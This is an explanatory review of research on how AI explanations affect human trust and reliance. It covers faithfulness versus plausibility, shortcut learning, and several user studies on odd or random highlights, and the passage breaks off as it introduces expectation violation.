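# Human trust in AI explanations, and what unreasonable explanations do to work with a model

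## What do trust, reliance and an unreasonable explanation mean?

An AI explanation is anything a system shows a person as the reason for one of its outputs. Medical software may mark the area of a scan that counted towards a diagnosis, a lending system may list the factors behind a credit score, and a chatbot may add a paragraph defending its answer. Developers add explanations because many modern models are neural networks, which run on huge numbers of learned numerical weights that nobody can read as reasons. The field that builds these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. Its researchers have often given trust as their motive, reasoning that people who can see why a system produced an answer should be better able to decide whether to depend on it.

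A model's explanation can mislead people about whether its answer is right, because a right answer can come with a reason that looks absurd to the reader, and a wrong answer with one that looks excellent. Studies of how people respond to explanations use some ordinary words, such as trust and reliance, in narrower senses than the everyday ones.

### Three ways to explain one answer

In an invented example, a model labels each photograph as either "cat" or "dog". Its developers trained it on several thousand photographs that people had labelled. Someone gives it a picture of a terrier on a sofa, and it outputs "dog".

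A highlight explanation colours the part of the picture that most influenced the output, such as the terrier's muzzle. An explanation by example shows a few training photographs that the model processes in a similar way to the picture, perhaps of three other terriers. A written explanation gives a sentence such as "The animal has a long muzzle and a broad nose." Any of these can be strange. The highlight could cover the armrest, the similar examples could be a spaniel, a tabby and an empty sofa, and the sentence could be about the colour of the cushions.

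The forms of explanation differ in what they leave unclear. A highlight on the muzzle shows where the model found something that mattered, but not which property mattered, such as shape, colour or fur texture. With similar examples, the reader has to guess what the photographs have in common. A sentence names the property, but it may come from a separate component trained to imitate explanations that people wrote. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that nothing then guarantees that the text matches how the model reached its label.

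Highlights are often estimates too. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), divides the photograph into patches, greys out random selections of them and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the output based on which patches are visible, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. The patches with the largest positive weights become the highlight. The result describes the model's behaviour only for images close to this photograph, and sometimes it fails even for those. In an example from the paper, a model labels sepia photographs "retro", and no choice of patches explains the label because the tint covers the whole picture.

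### Correct, faithful, plausible

An explanation is faithful if it truly describes what made the model give its output, and plausible if it fits what the reader thinks a good reason for the answer would be. Both are separate from whether the answer is correct. An unreasonable explanation is one that a person finds implausible, whether or not it is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. For text that language models write, *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) ties plausibility to coherent, human-like reasoning, so how the text reads matters more. Under both definitions, plausibility depends on the reader as well as the explanation. For example, a dog breeder and a child may disagree about whether ear shape is a good reason to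 label something "dog".

Faithfulness is harder to establish, and people cannot judge it just by looking at an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to check an explanation would not need one. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting the parts of the input the explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. These tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still treats the validation of faithfulness as an open problem. Faithfulness also comes in degrees, since any explanation short of the complete model leaves something out. Treating it as a yes-or-no property is a simplification, but it is good enough for laying out the cases.

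Suppose most of the dog photographs in the training data show a lead and hardly any of the cat photographs do, so a model can score well by responding to leads. All eight combinations can occur with two test pictures, one of a dog and one of a cat with folded ears.

| Correct? | Plausible? | Faithful? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Dog, output "dog". The highlight covers the muzzle, and the muzzle drove the output. |
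| yes | yes | no | Dog, output "dog". The highlight covers the muzzle, but the lead drove the output. |
| **yes** | **no** | **yes** | Dog, output "dog". The highlight covers the lead, and the lead drove the output. |
| **yes** | **no** | **no** | Dog, output "dog". The highlight covers a blank wall, but the muzzle drove the output. |
| **no** | **yes** | **yes** | Cat, output "dog". The highlight covers the folded ears, and the ears drove the output. |
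| **no** | **yes** | **no** | Cat, output "dog". The highlight covers the folded ears, but a lead on the floor drove the output. |
| no | no | yes | Cat, output "dog". The highlight covers the lead, and the lead drove the output. |
| no | no | no | Cat, output "dog". The highlight covers a blank wall, but the lead drove the output. |

The rows in bold cover the two situations that matter most here, a correct answer with an implausible reason and a wrong answer with a plausible one. Each situation takes up two rows because the user can't see whether the explanation is faithful. For example, a highlight on the lead may expose a real fault in the model, while a highlight on the blank wall may come from a poor explainer attached to a sound model, but in both cases the user sees a correct answer with an implausible reason.

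Even a faithful explanation of a sensible decision can look senseless. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe text classifiers with two components, one that selects some of the words and one that predicts the label from those words alone. Researchers usually accept this design as proof that the selected words are a faithful explanation. But training can lead the first component to signal the label by position, selecting words from the start of the text for one label and from the end for the other, whatever the words are. The selection then looks random to a reader who assumes that the model reasons roughly as a person would, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect this reader to lose trust even if the decision was reasonable.

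Among the wrong answers, the faithful highlight on the folded ears at least lets the reader look at the ears and see how the model got the label wrong. The unfaithful explanation hides the source of the error. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying reason to be the model's own. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) observes that even a plausible and objectively correct explanation can be unfaithful, if the model reached the same conclusion by another route. The second row of the table shows such a case, which would not alarm any reader.

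### Shortcuts, and being right for the wrong reasons

The lead is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but has no valid connection with it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts by their consequences, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. A model that relies on the lead will pass any test in which the dogs wear leads, but fail at a shelter that photographs its dogs without leads.

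*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) gives a more formal definition. Some features of the input are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A correlation between any other feature and the label is spurious, and a shortcut appears when a model bases its decision on a spurious correlation. Such correlations may exist in the world, as with waterbirds, which appear on water more often than landbirds do. They may also arise from how people gathered the data, for example if only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Which features are relevant depends on the intended task. If someone wanted to sort the pictures by habitat, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the shortcut. Many papers call the shortcut feature a confounder, although in the study of causation that word means a common cause of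 two correlated things.

A model is right for the wrong reasons when its prediction is correct but rests on a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues give a real example, a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that it used words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The test messages came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so the accuracy figure did not reveal the shortcut.

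Researchers also call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic for German audiences in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face, and almost always failed when he could not see the questioner.

### Trust, reliance and perceived accuracy

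The standard definitions of trust and reliance predate modern AI and come from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on studies of autopilots and industrial control systems. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and distinguishes it from reliance: "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". The review takes from social psychology the idea that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Perceived accuracy, a person's own estimate of how often the system is right, is one of the beliefs that shape trust. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. They measure reliance, how far a person follows the system's output, by watching what people do.

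Perceived accuracy, trust and reliance can differ from one another. Imagine a clerk at an animal shelter who uses the cat-or-dog model to file photographs. She has checked a batch and reckons that the model is right 95 times in 100. The highlights keep landing on leads, which bothers her, so she gives the model a low trust score on a questionnaire. She still accepts every label, because she has four hundred photographs to file before lunch. People can also trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and mean to use it but do not have the time to engage it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists other influences on reliance, including people's estimate of their own correctness and what they stand to gain or lose. A drop in trust scores on a questionnaire therefore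 does not show that anyone would behave differently.

Overreliance means following a system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both definitions depend on whether the advice is correct because, as *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes, researchers have not agreed on how often people should accept it. A clerk who accepts all 100 labels from a model that gets 90 right overrelies ten times and never underrelies. Her results are good, even though she has not distinguished the correct labels from the wrong ones.

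Newer studies also consider what the person would have answered alone. If the clerk already thought "dog", her agreement with the model doesn't show that she relied on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people follow AI advice in the right cases. Twenty of them used a multi-step procedure, typically one in which participants answer, see the advice, and then give a final answer.

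Trust is calibrated when it is high where the system is right and low where it is wrong. Suppose a model labels 800 daytime photographs and 200 night photographs, and gets 792 of the daytime ones and 108 of the night ones right. Its accuracy is 90% overall, but 99% by day and 54% by night. A clerk who expects 90% everywhere is right about the average but will still accept dozens of wrong labels on night photographs. The clerk's trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions or situations instead of the system as a whole.

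### When trust is warranted

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) treats trust in a model's correctness as trust that the patterns separating its correct cases from its incorrect ones are available to the user. Its example is a model that is right half the time on a two-way choice, no better than a coin toss. If an explanation reveals that the model is usually right about indoor photographs and usually wrong about outdoor ones, a user can tell which answers to accept, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

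People can trust a model to do more than give correct answers. Jacovi and colleagues use the word "contract" for a particular commitment, such as accuracy, privacy or equal treatment of different groups, and they argue that talk of trust is meaningless unless the contract is named. They also hold that trust requires risk. If a wrong answer would not harm the user, trust is not involved, so an experiment that asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither their trust nor whether the model deserves it. This demanding standard matters for much of the research on explanations, in which volunteers label pictures with nothing at stake.

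In their definition, trust is warranted when it is caused by the model's actual ability to keep the contract. A researcher could test this, in a thought experiment or a real one, by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring again. Trust is warranted to the extent that it changes with the model's ability, whereas trust that came from an attractive interface would stay the same. Warranted trust therefore requires more than trusting a model as much as it deserves. A person may trust a good model the right amount only because they like its interface, and that trust is unwarranted even if the model never fails. The same test applies to distrust, and warranted distrust is useful because it lets people keep working with an imperfect system.

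Jacovi and colleagues trace warranted trust to two sources. Extrinsic trust comes from behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Intrinsic trust comes from the reasoning, as when the doctor cites respectable studies. It requires that the user understand the model's true reasoning process, and that this process match the user's prior idea of acceptable reasoning. An explanation has to be faithful to meet the first requirement and plausible to meet the second. If a classifier has an excellent record but its explanation highlights the lead, the user has extrinsic grounds for trust but not intrinsic ones.

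## Do people trust an accurate model less when its reasons look wrong?

Users have reason to trust a model with an excellent record, even if its highlights keep landing on dog leads. Four user studies published between 2018 and 2020 bear on whether such odd highlights reduce that trust anyway. In each study, some participants who saw strange explanations rated the model lower than people who saw the same outputs with no explanation. The ratings measured different things, though, since some participants filled in a trust questionnaire and others only estimated how often the model was right. Only one of the studies let participants follow or reject the model's labels.

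### A learner that settles on the wrong rule

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, gave a short questionnaire to 17 undergraduates from an introductory deep learning course. Most of the paper concerns a training method in which users correct a model's explanations, but the students only watched a simulated model learn to sort 3×3-pixel black-and-white images into positive and negative. The researchers told them at the start that an image is positive if both top corners are white, and negative otherwise.

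Each student saw three sessions of five rounds. Each round showed an image, the model's label and the correct label from a knowledgeable annotator. The model got the first three rounds wrong and the last two right. Only the explanations differed between sessions. One session had no explanations. Another marked the two pixels that mattered most to the model, and in the last two rounds these were the two top corners. In the remaining session the marks never settled on the corners, so the model's reasons still looked wrong when its labels were right.

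After each session the students answered three yes-or-no questions. The table gives the number who said yes.

| Session | The model learned to classify correctly | The model learned the correct rule | I would like to check it on ten more images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 11 of 17 (65%) | 6 (35%) | 14 (82%) |
| Correct explanations | 13 (76%) | 11 (65%) | 12 (71%) |
| Wrong explanations | 5 (29%) | 2 (12%) | 7 (41%) |

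The fall in the middle column is not very surprising, since the marks showed the students that the model was using the wrong pixels. The fall in the column about classifying correctly is more informative, because the labels had not changed. Eleven students thought the model had learned to classify correctly when they saw no explanations, and only five thought so when they saw wrong ones. The students also became less interested in checking the model further. Teso and Kersting take this as a sign of confident distrust, because someone who has seen the wrong rule does not need another test. Boredom would have the same effect if the session with wrong explanations came last, as it does in the paper's numbering.

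This study is weak evidence. Each student accounts for almost six percentage points, and because everyone saw all three sessions, the wrong explanations may have looked worse next to the right ones. The model also wasn't accurate in any ordinary sense. It got two images right after getting three wrong, and guessing by coin flip would get two out of two right a quarter of the time.

Teso and Kersting later joined a larger team that redesigned the study. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, recruited 106 people through Facebook and a forum for computer science students at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The rule was the same, but this time each person saw only one version. Participants watched 30 images in three blocks of ten. The simulated model labelled 50% of the first block correctly, 70% of the second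 and 100% of the third. (A figure caption in the paper puts the middle value at 75%, which ten images can't produce.)

Thirty-three people saw no explanations. Another 36 saw red dots on the two pixels most relevant to the model, which were the two top corners from the sixth image onwards. The remaining 37 saw dots that, from the twelfth image onwards, consistently matched a wrong rule, that an image is positive if the middle and right-hand pixels of the top row are white.

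For example, an image whose top row is all white is positive under the correct rule. The model labels it positive, and the annotator confirms the label. People in the correct-rule group see dots on the two corners, while people in the wrong-rule group see dots on the middle and right-hand pixels. The label is still right for the wrong-rule group because an all-white top row satisfies both rules. The two rules give different labels for some other images.

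| Top row, left to right | Correct rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| white, white, white | positive | positive |
| white, black, white | positive | **negative** |
| black, white, white | negative | **positive** |
| any other | negative | negative |

The last row covers five of the eight possible patterns, so the two rules agree on six of the eight. On randomly coloured images, a model that used the wrong rule would be right about 75% of the time. Anyone who took the dots as accurate had good reason to expect mistakes from the model, even though it had just got ten out of ten. A very careful participant might also have wondered how a model with that rule got ten out of ten, since it would do so on random images only about 6% of the time.

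After each block, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I trust that the AI has learned the correct rule for classifying such images" on a five-point scale. At the end, they filled in psychologist Moritz Körber's 19-item Trust in Automation questionnaire, which covers topics such as how reliable and predictable the system is and how inclined the person is to trust systems in general.

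People who saw no explanations trusted the learned rule significantly more after the third block than after either earlier block (p < .001), and so did people who saw correct explanations. A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if there were no real difference. In the wrong-rule group, trust did not change significantly as the model went from chance to perfect accuracy (p = .20). This group also scored lower on the full questionnaire than people who saw no explanations (p = .0016) or correct ones (p = .0003). Schramowski and colleagues conclude that "people do not forgive wrong explanations if the predictions are correct". Correct explanations did not produce significantly more trust than no explanations.

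The block-by-block ratings are weaker support for this than they look, because participants knew the right rule and the dots displayed a different one. A person who disagreed that the model had learned the correct rule may just have read the display properly. The full questionnaire is better evidence, because most of it is not about the rule. The version people saw accounted for about 17% of the variation in their questionnaire scores, excluding variation explained by their familiarity with AI. This figure comes from a standard conversion of the published test statistic. People familiar with AI trusted the model more overall, averaging 2.82 against 2.51 for the rest, but there was no sign that familiarity changed the effect of the explanations (p = .75).

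With a p-value of .20, the study could also have missed a modest rise in trust because it was too small. Judging from the published figures, the analysis appears to have treated each person's three ratings as if they came from three different people, which usually makes a change over time harder to detect. The conclusion also requires a test of whether trust rose less in the wrong-rule group than in the others, but the researchers tested each group separately and did not report that comparison.

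### Odd highlights on cats and dogs

With 3 × 3 images, people can state the correct rule and see exactly how the model departs from it. But nobody can write down the rule for telling a cat from a dog, so when a highlight on a photograph looks wrong, the viewer can only sense that it is an odd place to look.

Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, tested this with 60 students and a simulated cat-or-dog classifier. The explanations were red boxes that the researchers drew by hand over parts of each photograph. Meaningful boxes covered features such as the eyes, ears, snout or paws, while meaningless ones mostly covered background, such as trees, or a nondescript patch of fur. Fourteen people rated how well each box picked out the animal, and the researchers revised or dropped any explanation if fewer than 80% of its ratings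 matched what they had intended. This is the only one of the four studies in which the researchers checked in advance that the strange explanations looked strange to people.

Six groups of students each saw a different version of the classifier. It was right on either 95% or 70% of the photographs, and it showed no boxes, meaningful boxes or meaningless ones. Each student reviewed 40 photographs, so they saw either 2 mistakes or 12. For each photograph, they said whether they agreed with the label, and those with boxes rated how well the boxes explained it. These questions were mainly meant to keep them attentive.

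The researchers then measured perceived accuracy in two ways. For the implicit measure, students looked at 50 new photographs, without labels or boxes, and predicted whether the system would get each one right. The percentage they expected it to get right was their estimate of its accuracy. For the explicit measure, they estimated its accuracy directly, from 0 to 100%. The researchers subtracted the accuracy each student had seen from each estimate. For example, a student who saw a 95% accurate system and expected it to get 40 of the 50 new photographs (80%) right would score minus 15 points on the implicit measure.

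On the implicit measure, students who had seen meaningless boxes gave lower estimates than students who had seen meaningful boxes (p < .01) or none (p < .001). The type of explanation accounted for 28.5% of the variation in the estimates (η² = 0.285). On the explicit measure, it accounted for 13.0% (η² = 0.130), and the only significant difference was that students with meaningless boxes gave lower numbers than students with none (p < .05). So the effect was stronger when students predicted case by case than when they summed up the same system in a number.

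Meaningful boxes did no better than no boxes, but students without boxes were already fairly close to the truth, so an explanation that raised their estimates would often have made those estimates less accurate. Students who saw the 70% system tended to overestimate its accuracy, perhaps because they didn't expect researchers to test something so poor. Those who saw the 95% system tended to underestimate it, perhaps because an estimate has little room to rise above 95%. Meaningless boxes lowered estimates for both systems, which made the underestimate of the 95% system worse but worked against the overestimate of the 70% system.

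Nourani and colleagues measured how accurate participants thought the classifier was, a belief that normally affects trust. Although their paper has "trust" in its title, participants did not fill in a trust questionnaire or decide whether to rely on the classifier. To connect perceived accuracy to trust, Nourani and colleagues cite *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), which reports large randomised experiments that measured trust both by self-report and by how often people revised their own predictions to match the model's. As Nourani and colleagues summarise those results, the accuracy that people observe affects their trust. A drop in perceived accuracy therefore probably comes with a drop in trust, but Nourani and colleagues go beyond their data when they write that people tended not to trust what they did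 not understand. The groups were also small, at about ten students each, and the boxes did not come from a real model.

### Random words in offensive tweets

No model produced the boxes on the cats and dogs, so they could not be faithful or unfaithful to one. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, trained real classifiers and varied how faithful the highlights were. They recruited 327 people online and kept the 286 who passed an attention check and completed enough of the survey, about 32 for each of nine conditions.

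Participants played a social media administrator who had to pick out offensive tweets for a company aimed at teenagers and young adults. Each person labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled a second set of 15 with a classifier's label shown next to each. The researchers called the second set very similar, but it was the same as the first, so a change of label could reveal the classifier's influence. At the end, participants filled in the same trust questionnaire that Schramowski and colleagues used.

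One classifier was a neural network that got 97% of the test tweets right. Another was a simpler model that weighs individual words, which the researchers weakened to 76% accuracy by setting every word's weight to plus or minus one. For the last, they trained the network on reversed labels, so it was right only 3% of the time.

Each classifier came with no highlights, faithful highlights or random ones. Each highlighted tweet had four coloured words, out of an average of 14 or 15. The researchers chose the faithful highlights using the simpler model's own word weights and, for the networks, an algorithm that selects the words that most affect the output. They picked the random highlights by chance. To check that the two versions differed, they gave each classifier only the four highlighted words and tested whether it produced the same label as for the whole tweet. For the 97% network, faithful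 highlights reproduced the label 98% of the time and random ones 74%. Guessing between two equally common labels would reproduce it 50% of the time, so the random words were poor explanations but still carried some information about the label.

The table gives the average trust score for each condition. The last column gives the share of times people switched to the classifier's label when it was wrong and they had labelled the tweet correctly by themselves.

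| Classifier accuracy | Highlights | Reported trust | Switched to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | none | 3.0 | 6% |
| 97% | faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 76% | none | 2.6 | 11% |
| 76% | faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 3% | none | 2.0 | 9% |
| 3% | faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | random | 2.0 | 7% |

At 97% accuracy, highlights lowered reported trust, and whether they were faithful made no difference. At 76%, only random highlights lowered trust significantly. They also lowered people's sense of understanding the system by 0.8 points, twice the drop in trust. At 3%, trust was low regardless of the highlights, and Papenmeier and colleagues observe that explanations did not fool anyone into trusting a bad classifier.

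Accuracy affected trust more than explanations did. Without highlights, trust was a full point lower for the worst classifier than for the best, whereas adding highlights lowered it by at most 0.4 points. But on this questionnaire, highlighting four random words in a mediocre classifier's tweets lowered trust by about 0.4 points, as much as the drop in accuracy from 97% to 76% did without highlights.

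Papenmeier and colleagues attribute the drop at 97% to people's expectation that a system reasons roughly as they do. Both kinds of highlight disappoint that expectation, they argue, since even the faithful ones reflect statistical patterns in the training tweets. This may be right, but nobody in the study rated how reasonable the highlights looked, and some of the faithful ones may have made perfect sense. People may also simply prefer a clean screen when the labels are nearly always right. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed a group that saw highlights chosen to look sensible.

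Participants' behavior with the 97% classifier didn't match the trust they reported. Those who saw no highlights gave it the highest trust scores, yet they adopted its wrong labels only 6% of the time. Those who saw faithful highlights reported less trust but adopted its wrong labels 36% of the time, a significant difference. Papenmeier and colleagues call this switching to the classifier's label "observed trust". It counts only cases in which the classifier was wrong, so it measures overreliance, and by that measure the faithful highlights did harm that the questionnaire didn't detect.

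Papenmeier and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues that may explain the mismatch. People complied more often with a request if it came with a reason, and when the request was small, an empty reason worked almost as well as a real one. Someone working through a list of tweets may accept a highlighted label with as little thought, then think harder about the system when answering a questionnaire.

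The 36% is based on very little data, however. A classifier that is 97% accurate makes at most one mistake in 15 tweets, so each person had only one chance to follow it when it was wrong. Papenmeier and colleagues describe their behavioural results as ambiguous and highly variable. Papenmeier (2019) also treats the two kinds of evidence as conflicting in *Trust in automated decision making*, the master's thesis behind the study.

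In the same data, people also sometimes switched from their own wrong label to the classifier's correct one. They did so less often when they saw random highlights than when they saw none. The rates were 19% and 26% for the 97% classifier, and 19% and 33% for the 76% classifier. The paper gives no significance test for these differences. If they are real, nonsensical highlights made people reject good advice more often, a change in behaviour that would match the drop in trust with the 76% classifier.

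### What made the explanations strange

The explanations in these studies are strange in different ways. In the wrong-rule group of Schramowski and colleagues, the dots showed that the model had learned something false, and participants could work out which images it would get wrong. Low trust was sensible there, provided the dots described the model accurately.

A red box on a patch of fur doesn't support that conclusion, because the fur's texture might be a good way to tell a cat from a dog, or the box might be a crude summary of a sound decision. Nourani and colleagues note that such a highlight could be faithful. The students who saw meaningless boxes expected more failures than they had seen, but had no specific failure to point to. The random words in the tweets gave people almost no information about the classifier. Participants who marked the 76% classifier down were reacting to noise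 that the researchers had added, though they couldn't have known that.

People therefore reacted similarly to proof of a fault, an odd-looking highlight and noise. That fits the idea that they judge an explanation by whether it looks reasonable, because they cannot see whether it is faithful. It also limits what any one study can show about accurate models. The study with 3 × 3 images is the clearest case of reasons alone lowering a trust score, but its model was perfect for only ten images and the reasons were demonstrably wrong. The cat-or-dog study used a 95% accurate system whose highlights merely looked odd, but it had no trust score. The tweet study had both a 97% accurate classifier and a trust score, but faithful highlights lowered trust as much as random ones, so the drop can't be attributed to the highlights looking strange.

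The participants had nothing to lose if the model was wrong, and they did not need its help with images as simple as a 3 × 3 grid or a photograph of a cat. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites findings that stand-in tasks and subjective ratings do not predict how people perform in real decision tasks, and this limitation applies to all four studies.

A larger experiment, *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), used a more realistic task, but it compared explanations with no explanations and did not vary how reasonable they looked. In 2022, 218 people assessed six job applicants from their CVs and an algorithm's suitability scores. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% below the applicant's true suitability. The researchers measured the clash of expectations that Papenmeier and colleagues had only inferred, and found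 that it fully accounted for the effect of inaccurate scores on trust. Explanations did not make people more likely to notice such a clash. They made little difference to how closely people followed accurate scores, but people who had explanations stayed closer to the inaccurate ones. The faithful highlights seemed to have the same effect on readers of the tweets.

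## Why do strange explanations lower trust in some studies and not in others?

In all four studies of odd-looking explanations, the explanations led at least some participants to rate the model lower. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020), a much larger experiment, found no significant drop, even though some of its highlights missed the face in a task about faces. Other researchers have found that a reason with no content can make people more willing to comply with a request or follow a recommendation. None of the three main ideas about what causes these reactions fits all the results.

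### Highlights that miss the face

Chu and colleagues asked 1,058 people on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk to guess the ages of people in photographs. Each participant made ten guesses in one of 13 versions of the task, with about 80 people per version. The average error was 10.0 years for people who worked alone, 8.5 for the model, and 8.4 for people who saw the model's prediction before guessing.

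Three versions added highlights to the prediction. The first used highlights computed from the original model, which fell mostly around the eyes and on lines in the face. The second used highlights from another model, which the researchers had trained on photographs altered so that the background got brighter with the person's age. This model learned to use the background as a shortcut, and its highlights often covered the wall as well as the face. The third used patches of colour placed at random near the edge of the picture. Every prediction came from the original model, so only the highlights differed.

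The researchers measured trust as the distance in years between a person's guess and the model's prediction. This measures reliance rather than trust, and only loosely, because someone who would have guessed 34 without the model appears to trust a prediction of 35. The table compares each version with one that showed only the prediction. A positive number means that people's guesses were further from the prediction.

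| Highlights | Change in distance from the prediction (95% interval) | Average rating of the highlights, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| From the model itself | −0.4 years (−1.1 to 0.4) | 5.37 |
| From the shortcut model | +0.5 years (−0.4 to 1.2) | 5.05 |
| Random | +0.5 years (−0.3 to 1.5) | 4.71 |

Neither the changes nor the differences between the three kinds of highlight were statistically significant. This doesn't show that faulty highlights have no effect, because the estimates point in the expected direction and the data are compatible with random highlights pushing guesses up to 1.5 years further away, from a baseline distance of 3.7 years. Chu and colleagues designed the experiment to detect differences of one year, so they could easily have missed a difference of half a year.

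The effect may also depend on whether the prediction looks doubtful. Where the model's error was larger than average, random highlights moved people's guesses away from the prediction by an estimated 1.0 year among their better guesses and 1.4 years among their worse ones. Where the model's error was smaller than average, the estimates were 0.0 and 0.4 years. These figures are only weak evidence because none was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, and the researchers had sorted the cases partly by the guesses they were trying to explain.

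Participants had also read a description of the model's performance, which might have reassured them. Two more versions of the task showed the same faulty highlights without the description. People's guesses were no further from the predictions than before, so reassurance probably doesn't explain the result.

The ratings in the last column are surprisingly high for patches of colour that miss the face. This may be partly because the researchers asked at once how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable. A patch of colour on a wall could rate well because it is easy to understand. Some participants did notice the problem, including one who described the shortcut model's highlights as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another thought the model had done a poor job of recognising faces but still judged it by its answers, writing that "the ages sound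 mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

### Reasons with nothing in them

People might also be persuaded simply because they are given a reason, whatever it says. This idea comes from an experiment at a copying machine in a New York university library, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). The researchers approached 120 people who were about to make copies and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which the researchers called "placebic", after the placebo. The favour was considered small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

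| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

Langer and colleagues argue that people handle small requests by habit. A favour that comes with a reason fits a familiar pattern, so they agree without considering the reason. When the favour inconveniences them, they consider the reason, and an empty one no longer persuades them.

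The evidence from this famous experiment is thin. In a blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman calculates that for small favours, the empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 14. That is only just significant, and the difference amounts to five people. The evidence that empty reasons work for small favours but not for large ones is weaker still, because that difference has a standard error of 19 points. Gelman also objects to how people retell the study. Many writers have taken it to show that any reason is as good as a real one, but Langer and her colleagues later insisted on the weaker claim that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

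A partial replication by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), did not reproduce the result. Its experimenters also tested reasons that people might resent. Gelman reports that "because I don't want to wait" got less agreement than "because I feel really sick", and that in two further studies reasons people might resent did worse than the requests from the original experiment. So at least some of the people at the copier were listening to what the reason was. This matters for AI explanations because a strange reason, unlike an empty one, gives the listener something to object to.

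Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to plan a diet for an imaginary mother, using a mock-up of a nutrition app. Ten saw no explanations. Ten saw real ones, for example that the app needed the mother's age, weight and height to calculate figures such as her minimum calorie intake. The other ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

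Only two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who got empty explanations and all ten who got real ones. The app also recommended a salad for lunch, although the participants knew the mother disliked salad. Nobody without explanations chose it, while four people in each of the other groups did.

Eiband and colleagues had ten people in each group and did not attempt statistical tests. The salad result also has a simpler explanation than the effect of the word "because". One of the empty explanations was that people would do best by following the recommendation, "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason it gives is empty, but it also promises people the best result. The four people who chose the salad after reading it said that they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they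 may have been responding to that promise.

Still, the study suggests a way to interpret the age-guessing result. If people trust a model more when it gives an explanation, but less when the explanation looks wrong, the two effects could cancel out. People shown strange explanations would then trust the model about as much as people shown none. For this reason, Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers use empty explanations as a baseline. Chu and colleagues had no such baseline, but they compared their good highlights directly with the random ones. The estimates differed by 0.9 years, which was not statistically significant.

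### When the output is a surprise

One proposed mechanism is expectation violation, in which people trust a system less because its output differs from what they expected. Hunsicker and colleagues tested this in a study of job applicants and algorithmic suitability scores.

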